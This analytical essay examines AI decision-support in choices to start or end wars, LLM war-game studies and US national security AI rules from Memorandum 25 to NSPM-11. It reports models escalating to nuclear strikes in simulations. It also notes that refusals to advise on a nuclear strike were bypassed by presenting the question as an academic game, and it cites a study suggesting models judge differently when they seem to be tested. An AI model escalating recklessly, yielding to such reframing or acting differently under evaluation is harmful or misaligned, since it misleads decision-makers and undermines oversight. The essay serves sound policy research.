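Directive 3000.09 and the Joint Chiefs' targeting doctrine don't cover the decision to go to war. The War Powers Resolution, which does, requires the President to report to Congress the circumstances that made him send forces, his legal authority, and the expected scope and length of the fighting. He doesn't have to mention a program in that report, even if its estimate of an 80 percent chance of attack persuaded him. None of these texts names an official who must approve advisory software for such a decision.

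The same gap exists for decisions about ending a war. Suppose a model estimates that the enemy will run out of missiles in nine days, so the President turns down a ceasefire, but the enemy has enough for two months. The estimate may lead to more deaths than any single targeting error, even though no weapon has selected a target and no officer has approved one on the model's advice.

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard lead a research project on AI and the "resort to force", the lawyers' term for starting a war or a military intervention. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they call the lack of international rules on this use of AI a regulatory blind spot. The gap exists partly because negotiators have concentrated on AI used in the fighting, advisory software doesn't look like a weapon and often has civilian uses, leaders deliberate in secret, and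 states guard their freedom to decide on war.

Two steps in 2024 were early signs of change, though neither set out what a government should do when an AI model recommends a first strike. A summit in Seoul produced a non-binding document, supported by 61 states, that lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI. In December, the UN General Assembly asked for views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

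### Two routes from software to war

Erskine and Miller describe automated self-defence, in which a government lets a machine answer an attack without waiting for a person, as one of two ways software could help to start a war. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, wrote a scenario for their project in which encounters between underwater drones escalate into war, partly because one of the machines fails to recognise a warning shot. She asks how careful a state must have been beforehand to avoid legal responsibility for the result. The Pentagon's directive would cover an armed underwater drone, but an automated reply to a cyberattack could start a war without falling under it.

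The other route is a decision-support system that supplies some of the predictions and recommendations behind a leader's decision. Erskine and Miller group the dangers of both routes under four "complications", which they first set out in 2024:

- Deterrence depends on each side guessing what the other will do, and leaders base those guesses on human caution and fear. They may guess wrongly if software has shaped the other side's choice.
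- Officials who rely on software may lose the skill and the confidence to reject its advice.
- A government may be unable to explain why it went to war, because nobody can trace how the model reached its estimate. It would then be hard to hold anyone responsible for an illegal war.
- Software can change the organisation that uses it, including which officials and which views reach the leader.

They also doubt that a President would face a single "loop". The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which compete, and each may build its own AI tools. A President could therefore receive several conflicting assessments in a crisis. Erskine and Miller regard this as a further burden, but the disagreement could also help him by showing how uncertain the estimates were, unless all the agencies had bought the same model.

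Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", but concede that their argument is speculative. Their evidence is indirect. Contractors have tested software that predicts attacks, intelligence agencies use AI in their analysis, and AI companies have dropped or worked around their own limits on military use. Scale AI, for example, promotes a version of Meta's Llama model for planning military operations. None of this shows that a leader has gone to war on a model's advice, but outsiders might never find out if one did.

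Several contributors to the project propose changes to institutions. Yee-Kuang Heng wants governments to train decision-makers, challenge groupthink and reorganise the settings in which they meet. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body, through which designated people would take responsibility for decisions that otherwise couldn't be attributed to any individual. Osonde Osoba wants a minimum standard of governance for organisations that combine people and AI. Sarah Logan considers how to apportion blame after an unjust war, when investigators may find no proper record of how leaders decided. She would borrow rules of evidence from international criminal law. The Australian National University (2025) published the project's recommendations to the Australian government, whose defence department paid for the research.

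Training and a named responsible official would be the easiest of these to adopt, since neither needs a treaty or reveals how a leader thinks. An official who must answer for a model's advice also has a reason to test it first. An oversight body would be harder to adopt because it would need access to a government's most closely guarded deliberations, and in a fast crisis it might not meet until after the first strike.

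### The war games of 2024

Researchers have run simulated crises to see what language models would do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of invented nations. Another model described the consequences of each nation's actions. All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare, but escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results from 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

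In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis, with no nuclear options, to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups agreed on much of the overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive on particular actions, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

These studies established that escalation was worth testing for. All the models tested are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of the advice a government would get today.

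### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

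On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, then forecast its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the action with one that was one to three steps worse. Only the side that suffered the accident would know about it.

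| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Share of games in which it reached 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Share of games in which it reached 850, the score for threatening major cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
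| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games, and in his main text Payne attributes both cases to accidents. The model had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other. In some footnotes Payne writes instead that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text is probably right because it explains the accidents in detail.

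Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne reports that 95 percent of the games "saw tactical nuclear use", which probably overstates how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. He counts every action scored at 450 or above, including two threats, scored at 850 and 950. He also notes three times when a side threatened the enemy's cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents could also push a milder action past the 450 threshold.

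GPT-5.2 changed the most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline it was restrained and lost every game against the other models, while its median peak was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline its median peak was 900, and it won six games out of eight. Suppose the deadline made no difference and those six wins fell at random among its twelve games. The chance that all six would fall in the eight deadline games is the number of ways to choose six games from eight, divided by the number of ways to choose six from twelve:

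C(8,6) ÷ C(12,6) = 28 ÷ 924 ≈ 3 percent

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the figure doubles if we also count an equally lopsided result in the other direction. But the deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines used different stories from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

### Asking the same question five times

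Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested models on separate scenarios instead of in an interactive game, which gave them far more data. Two international relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by picking from a fixed list of options, for a total of 380,560 responses.

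Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Recommendations to threaten nuclear force were much more common, making up between 8 and 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Averaged across models, the share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use was 31 percent when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

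All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43 percent of the time. This is a strict test, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would be unanimous on only about 44 percent of prompts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on about 84 percent of prompts, and the tested models did so on 67 percent. They therefore seem to have been consistent on some prompts and badly split on others.

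On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42 percent. An aide who asked DeepSeek once and put the answer in a briefing might not know that another run could have produced a different answer. Running the question several times would easily reveal this inconsistency, but it wouldn't show whether a consistent answer was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

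A prompt's wording can affect a model's advice as much as chance can. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last round of a contest over an invented resource. Only the model's own side had nuclear weapons, so a launch would win the game without risk of retaliation. The prompts differed only in language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

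*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight AI models on a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion, and much less often when it emphasised norms. "Escalation" included economic pressure and harsh rhetoric, so the result applies more to diplomacy than to war. It still suggests that the staff who write the prompt strongly influence the advice.

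### The people who receive the advice

A model's recommendation matters only if somebody acts on it. In the largest relevant experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could then change their answers.

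People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

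The result suggests that a short AI course, meant as a safeguard, might turn sceptical officials into credulous ones. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone. But it is a good reason for governments to test officials after a course instead of assuming that it worked.

Members of the public may also be a poor guide to how officers behave. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with demographically similar civilians on a target-identification task. The cadets seemed better at judging when to rely on the algorithm. Their training may explain this, but the study couldn't establish the cause, and cadets are much more junior than the people who brief a President. Paul Lushenko came closer in a 2025 experiment by asking senior American officers how an AI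 system's features would affect their trust in it for strategic decisions. Stated trust is weaker evidence than behaviour, though, because officers may say they distrust AI and still accept its answers.

Identifying an aircraft also differs from deciding on war because an aircraft is either hostile or it isn't, so researchers can count how often bad advice led someone to the wrong answer. Nobody can score a decision to blockade a port that way, and an official may never learn that the model was wrong.

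### From a game to a real crisis

There are several reasons to doubt that models would give a real President the same alarming answers they gave in the war games. The most obvious is the wording of the prompts. In Payne's first-strike scenario, each model read that its enemy might launch within hours, that failing to act first meant "certain destruction", and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A person who believed this might attack too. In another scenario, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win everything.

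The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. The models couldn't see the formula, but they could see the result of each turn. Conceding would normally have lost them territory, which makes their refusal to concede much less surprising. The threat to attack cities also earned its full score only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules gave a reason to use one.

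Payne can fairly reply that the prompts can't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. A real crisis could also produce prompts just as loaded as his. Intelligence officers who feared a surprise attack might well describe it in language close to that of the first-strike scenario, and the model would have no independent way to tell that they were exaggerating.

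The stakes in these experiments were invented, and models may respond to that. In Touchent's study, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, and took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore exaggerate what a model would recommend if asked directly, but they also show how easily a planning staff could get around a refusal. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that models may also behave differently when they seem to be under test, which would make reassuring results as doubtful as alarming ones.

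The most important difference is that the models in these games acted alone. Payne's models played the leaders, and nobody could overrule them. Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations that no official read. To predict a government's decisions from a model's recommendations, we need to know how often officials would follow the model and what they would have done without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials acting alone would make a nuclear threat in 5 percent of severe crises, while a model recommends one in 20 percent. If officials simply adopt the model's advice in three crises out of ten and otherwise decide as before, the share of crises with a nuclear threat becomes

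0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

The risk nearly doubles even though people make every decision. But if the model recommended a threat in only 2 percent of crises, the share would fall to 4.1 percent. Whether the advice is dangerous depends on how it compares with human judgment, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The experts in the 2024 US–China game are the closest baseline, but that study compared them with older models in a crisis without nuclear weapons.

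A better experiment would put teams of experienced officials through a simulated crisis, give randomly chosen teams a model's advice, and compare what the teams decided. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong, to test whether officials catch bad recommendations. None of the war games with language models has measured this.

Current models can recommend serious escalation, sometimes change their advice from one run to the next, and are highly sensitive to how a question is worded. The evidence so far justifies testing any model before a leader's staff uses it, but it isn't enough to predict that AI advisers would make war more likely.

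### Whether AI could slow escalation

Human advisers get tired and frightened, grow too attached to a plan, and keep quiet when the leader seems to have decided. Karina Vold, a philosopher who contributed to Erskine and Miller's project, argues that decision-support systems could improve strategic reasoning by helping commanders narrow down and rank their options, picture how a plan might unfold, and cope with fatigue and emotion.

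Staff could also use a model to find arguments against the favoured plan. Suppose a leader believes that a rival's troop movements are preparation for an invasion. Staff could ask a model for every innocent explanation, the evidence that would support each one, and what an analyst should check in the next six hours. A junior officer might hesitate to raise these explanations with a President for fear of harming his career, a concern that doesn't apply to a model. The leader would lose little by checking them, and could avoid a war if one of them was right.

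Some experimental evidence supports using models to widen the choice of options. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. All 14 of those on arms control proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the alternatives were close to what the model usually chose, according to at least one of the two experts who reviewed them. Of the 12 that were not, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

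That sample is small, but it supports asking a model for ideas before asking it to rank them. Payne's models had eight ways to make concessions and used none of them, so a ranked list might put every concession at the bottom. A leader who saw the same options unranked, each with its risks and the reasons it might fail, would be less likely to treat the first as the answer. Vold counts prioritising among the benefits of AI, and it does save time, but on present evidence the ranking is the least trustworthy part of a model's advice.

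Models are also likely to be least reliable in nuclear crises, where the danger is greatest. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that these crises are so rare that a system trained on other crises could miss or misread their signals. A model might list ten plausible reasons for a rival's behaviour but omit the true one because it had no precedent. Officials would then wrongly believe they had tested their assumptions thoroughly.

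A government that wanted the benefits of AI advice could require a few simple precautions. Staff could put each important question to more than one model, repeat it several times in different words, and tell the leader how often the answers differed. They could attach the prompts to the briefing so that a sceptical adviser could see what the models had been given. They could also ask for the case against force whenever they asked for the case in favour. These steps would take minutes, which is too long when responding to a missile warning but not for most decisions to start or widen a war.

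None of them would restrain a leader who had already decided to fight. In the Greenland study, changes in the wording of the prompt shifted the models' recommendations in both directions, so staff who wanted a particular recommendation could keep rewriting the prompt until they got it. The President's briefing might then contain only the last answer.

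## Presidential rules on national security AI, 2024 to 2026

From October 2024 to June 2026, American agencies had to warn the President when intelligence analysis they sent him was based solely on AI output. Joe Biden's administration made this rule and others on nuclear weapons, casualty estimates and surveillance. The rules applied to both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Donald Trump rescinded them all in one sentence of NSPM-11. His memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for AI and leaves most of the detail to policies that officials were to write later.

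### Nine prohibited uses

The Biden administration issued Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, on 24 October 2024. It told agencies to adopt AI quickly and to manage the risks. It also aimed to keep the use of AI consistent with the President's authority to decide when to order military operations. Few published American rules have come closer to addressing AI's role in the decision to go to war, but the memorandum set no procedure for that decision.

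The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). They covered AI in national security systems, which are the government's information systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Agencies could not use AI with the aim of doing any of the following:

- profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercised their legal rights;
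- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantaging someone because of race, sex, religion, disability or a similar trait;
- inferring someone's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
- inferring someone's religion, race, sexual orientation, disability or politics from biometric data alone;
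- estimating civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had rigorously tested the software and trained staff oversaw the estimate;
- making the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum;
- issuing reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning the reader;
- removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

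Several of these bans were weaker than they appeared. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. An analyst could avoid the duty to warn readers by adding one non-AI source. The nuclear ban was the strongest because it had no exceptions, but it closely followed the wording of the 2022 posture review, including the undefined word "critical".

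The framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that neither document imposed significant new restrictions on these weapons, although they were the main concern of many arms control campaigners.

An agency head could add to the list of prohibited uses but not shorten it. Only the President or the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet, could amend the framework. Nobody outside the government could enforce it in court.

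### High-impact uses and their waivers

Agencies could pursue a "high-impact" use if they followed a set of minimum safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, safety or civil rights, among other things. The framework presumed that certain activities were high-impact, including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time for military action using only biometrics, and producing finished intelligence analysis using only AI.

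Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. If an American command had wanted similar software, the software would have been presumed high-impact because its scores inform decisions about people's safety. Before anyone used it, the Pentagon would have had to document that it suited the task better than the alternatives and that its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Engineers would have had to test it in realistic conditions, and where practicable, someone outside the development team would have evaluated it too. Operators would have needed training in how it fails, and the Pentagon would have needed a process to reduce automation bias.

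Those are serious demands, and a tester who followed them might well have found an error rate like the 10 percent that Israeli staff reportedly measured. But the framework set no maximum error rate and no minimum time for reviewing each name. The Pentagon could have decided that the benefits outweighed a 10 percent error rate, and a fully trained officer could then have approved each person as a target in 20 seconds.

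The presumptions also covered people more clearly than buildings. Software that moved the Minab compound up a target list might have met the general definition of high-impact use, but the Pentagon itself would have decided whether it did.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive safeguards for a particular system after consulting civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to find in writing that applying a safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The White House framework limited a waiver to one year, though the officer could renew it. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

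These conditions were much tighter than those on waivers of the Pentagon's senior review, which have no time limit and which nobody has to publish. The power also did not extend to the nine prohibited uses. Its main weakness was that it belonged to the chief AI officer, whom Memorandum 25 made responsible for both promoting AI in the agency and managing its risks. An officer might spend a year trying to get a system into service and then have to judge whether its safeguards were an unacceptable obstacle.

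Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying the safeguards. By then Trump had been in office for three months, so his appointees, not Biden's, decided how seriously to take the safeguards.

### What NSPM-11 requires of commanders and machines

NSPM-11 mainly aims to speed up AI adoption. Its introduction blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and the first of its four goals is to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. A few of the memorandum's clauses also affect human control.

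It refers repeatedly to the *chain of command*, defined as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. The word "individuals" implies that an AI agent can't hold a place in the chain, which is useful if officers are tempted to treat a program's recommendation as an order. But the chain of command only determines whose decision it is, so a general who told software to choose every target in a province would arguably still be in charge.

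The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It is controllable if people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed".

This definition of control describes a human on the loop at most. It doesn't require anyone to act before the system does, or to be able to correct it in time. Suppose targeting software puts a clinic on a strike list, aircraft bomb it, and officers find the mistake the next day and correct the software. The officers have met the definition, because they monitored the outcome and took corrective action. Directive 3000.09 is stricter on supervised weapons, requiring that an operator be able to stop one before it does unacceptable damage. Steerability wouldn't have saved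 the clinic either, since a program can follow its objectives perfectly while using an incorrect record.

Under the accountability clause, commanders, directors and agency heads at every level of command "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". The obligations in the preceding sentences concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, not the use of force. A commander who approves an unlawful strike on an AI program's advice is answerable under the law of war and military law, as he was before the memorandum.

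NSPM-11 uses the words "human oversight" only once, in a complaint about how America's competitors use AI. It does not mention nuclear weapons or human judgment over the use of force. It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, and then review it every year, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep the directive's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment.

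NSPM-11 directed the Committee on National Security Systems, working with the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to replace the 2024 framework with a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent with the rules for civilian systems as appropriate. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that a later memorandum, NSPM-12, gives the committee four principal members: the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the National Security Agency. The first three act through their chief information officers. These officials are well suited to securing networks, but none of them works mainly on civilian harm or civil liberties, though others may advise the committee.

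NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The framework counts as associated guidance, since Biden's officials wrote it to carry out the memorandum. It is less clear whether the phrase also cancelled the guidance that individual departments had to write for their own staff. Another clause requires agencies to update their policies after the new guidance appears, which suggests that some old policies were to stay in force until then. The rescission took effect immediately, but the replacement policy was not due for 90 days.

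### The two sets of rules compared

| | Memorandum 25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Named prohibitions | Nine, including removing a human from nuclear decisions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Approvals | Senior leaders approve uses that pose significant risks | None for individual uses; the governance policy could add some |
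| Waivers | Chief AI officers may waive minimum safeguards for up to a year, renewably | Agencies may exempt companies from contract termination for up to a year |
| Reporting | Waivers go to the national security adviser within three days, and high-impact uses annually | Exemptions go to two White House advisers within 30 days; the governance policy must add reporting rules |
| Public access | Public framework and yearly waiver totals; one classified annex | Public memorandum; one classified annex; no duty to publish the governance policy |

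The purpose of the rules changed considerably, as their waiver requirements show. In 2024 an official needed a waiver to use AI without a safeguard, whereas under NSPM-11 an official needs one to keep buying from a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The NSPM-11 provision is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

Both documents have a classified annex, and neither gives outsiders a right to sue. But under the 2024 rules, the public would have learned how many waivers each department granted. The Pentagon has refused to give that kind of figure for its senior reviews.

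### What became of the prohibitions

All nine prohibitions lost their presidential text on 5 June 2026, though other rules still cover much of what they covered.

Part of the nuclear prohibition survives in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, a weaker statement of policy by Congress. An early-warning program that replaced the officers who inform the President would have violated the framework but would not clearly conflict with section 1638.

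Presidential policy no longer specifically requires trained people to oversee any casualty estimate that software produces. Casualty estimates must still follow the Joint Chiefs' methodology, and the law of war still obliges commanders to take precautions for civilians. NSPM-11 also requires rigorous testing of AI systems in general.

The Constitution still protects speech, the right to a lawyer and equal treatment, so little changed on those points. NSPM-11 adds bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance, but the surveillance ban covers only what other laws already forbid.

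The bans on inferring emotions and on inferring traits such as religion from biometric data probably lost the most force. Some of those uses may be lawful, in which case only a policy would stop them, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent bans. It also has no ban on AI making final immigration decisions or on issuing AI-only reports without a warning. Immigration law and the intelligence agencies' standards for analysis may still limit both practices, but officials can rewrite agency standards without asking the President.

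The Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI also remain in place. Congress's auditors were still measuring projects against them in October 2026, four months after the rescission. KJZZ reports that the tenets stress department-wide oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring". They could matter in practice, since six of the ten officials the auditors surveyed had identified risks in using their projects in operations. But the tenets are only guidance, and they don't apply to the CIA.

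### What was due by September and October

NSPM-11 set deadlines for eleven products. Four were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026: the revised Directive 3000.09, the governance policy, the classified annex, and a roadmap for access to advanced computing. Seven more were due within 120 days, by 3 October. Three of those bear on control:

- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices;
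- standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security;
- a curriculum to train staff in using AI and in its limitations.

The other four concerned procurement, partnerships with companies, exchanges of data and models, and a reserve of outside experts.

By early December there was no public report of a revised directive. The status of the other products is unclear, and an agency could meet all of those deadlines without the public learning of it. The annex is secret, the strategy had to go to four White House officials for review before publication, and the testing methods are to be published only "where appropriate".

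The governance policy matters most here because a new list of prohibited or high-impact uses would naturally belong in it. The memorandum requires the policy to cover implementation and reporting, but doesn't require it to prohibit any uses or to require human approval for anything.

### Continuity or removed guardrails

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized the memorandum four days after Trump signed it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum replaced concrete instructions to agencies with general promises. According to EPIC, it tells agencies to respect rights and privacy but gives them little information on how to do so. EPIC also objects that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional and privacy protections also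 cover noncitizens in the United States.

Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave separate and more favourable assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, found "more continuity than change" in policy. He interpreted the chain-of-command language as a version of what experts from both parties have argued for years, that people must remain responsible for military AI. He also thought the directive was due for an update anyway, and that a clearer text would help because the public now reads a document meant for officials.

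Horowitz is largely right about weapons. The 2024 framework left them to Directive 3000.09, so rescinding the framework did not change which weapons need approval. He is also right that both Presidents wanted a responsible person behind each use of AI. EPIC has the stronger case on surveillance, intelligence analysis and software that marks people as threats, because the framework set out what agencies had to do before using such systems and NSPM-11 does not. The continuity Horowitz describes is one of principle, which gives officials little help in deciding whether a program needs an independent test.

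EPIC's case depends on the governance policy, which was due three months after EPIC wrote and could restore many of the safeguards. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, an advocacy group's statement issued on the day of the release, Rocco welcomed the orders to update policies and recruit technical staff. That statement also predated the plan's main rules.

Horowitz's own doubts were about implementation. He wrote that the White House had spent 18 months acting as though executive power had no constraints, so its promise of accountability would carry less weight than the same words from another administration. His objection applies more strongly to NSPM-11 than to Memorandum 25, because rules that rely on commanders' good judgment and contain few specific duties give an inspector or a member of Congress less to cite when that judgment is bad.

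### Who may draw the line

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, disagrees that the memorandum is deregulation. He thinks the government depends on technology it did not build and can't easily replace, and is looking for ways to trust it. He reads the memorandum as requiring officials to test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. He calls the standard precise, but its terms have definitions and no thresholds, so two agencies could test the same model and disagree about whether it was controllable.

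Nguyen's more important point is that NSPM-11 settles who controls a system after deployment, but not who decides what it may lawfully do. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a deployed system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's model for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its use. Nguyen asks whether the company, the executive branch through its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress should decide what a system may lawfully do.

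For now, the executive branch has the advantage over courts and companies. Its lawyers interpret the law, often in secret, before an agency acts, and courts usually can't rule until someone with a right to sue brings a case. A company can refuse to sell, but it may never learn how a classified program uses its model. It also answers to its owners rather than to voters, which is a fair objection to letting it decide on its own.

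Nguyen wants Congress to enact the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the accountability rules, and the revised weapons directive once the Pentagon has issued it. Unlike Memorandum 25, a statute would outlast a change of President. But copying the surveillance ban into law would achieve little unless Congress specified which searches and inferences to forbid. Enacting the whole weapons directive would fix in statute a text that the Pentagon now has to review every year. It would be easier to enact a few limits that shouldn't depend on the state of the technology, such as keeping a person in nuclear decisions, and leave the testing rules to the Pentagon.

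## Intelligence agencies' rules on AI analysis, covert action and cyber operations

When President Trump rescinded the 2024 framework, he also removed the rule that agencies must warn him about analysis based solely on AI. The intelligence agencies still have their own disclosure rule, in a directive that also makes staff responsible for what they write with AI. Other rules determine who may approve force when the United States acts in secret, outside its recognised war zones or through computer networks.

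### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order on intelligence, assigns the agencies their tasks and bans assassination. Ronald Reagan signed it in 1981, and George W. Bush revised it heavily in 2008. Successive administrations have held that the ban doesn't cover killing enemy fighters in an armed conflict or killing in self-defence. The order also limits what agencies may collect, keep and share about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Each agency handles that information under guidelines that the Attorney General has approved.

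The order doesn't mention AI, but its limits apply whether an analyst or a model handles the information. Suppose an agency gives a model 10,000 intercepted calls between foreign militants, and the model infers that one caller's sister in Ohio sends him money. The agency then has information about a US person that it didn't set out to collect, and the agency's guidelines control what it may do with that information. The order gives foreigners much less protection. If a model wrongly infers that a man abroad is a militant, he could be killed as a result, but the order doesn't require anyone to check the inference.

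### How analysts must write

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, sets the standards for their reports. Congress demanded better analysis in 2004 because of the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, as National Intelligence University recounts. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, to use all available sources, and to follow nine rules of tradecraft. Four of those rules are especially relevant to a report drafted by AI:

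- **Sourcing.** The report should identify its sources and methods and describe anything that affects their quality, such as age, bias or possible deception.
- **Uncertainty.** Analysts must express probability in fixed terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence in the evidence is a separate matter, and a confidence level may not appear in the same sentence as a probability.
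- **Assumptions.** The report should separate what the intelligence shows from what the analyst assumes or concludes.
- **Alternatives.** It should assess other plausible explanations, particularly when uncertainty is high.

Directive 203 doesn't mention AI either, and an analyst could easily break its rule on uncertainty without noticing. For example, she might write that a building is "very likely" a weapons workshop because a model gave it a score of 0.9. If the agency had checked 200 earlier buildings with that score and found that 130 were workshops, the probability would be 65 percent, which is only "likely" on the directive's scale. Without such a record, she can't match the score to any term on the scale.

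Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, an analyst who substantially changes the description of an intelligence source must indicate the change and explain it. A model might break this rule by shortening "a source with indirect access and a mixed record" to "a source" without noting the change, and nobody would know unless they compared the draft with the original.

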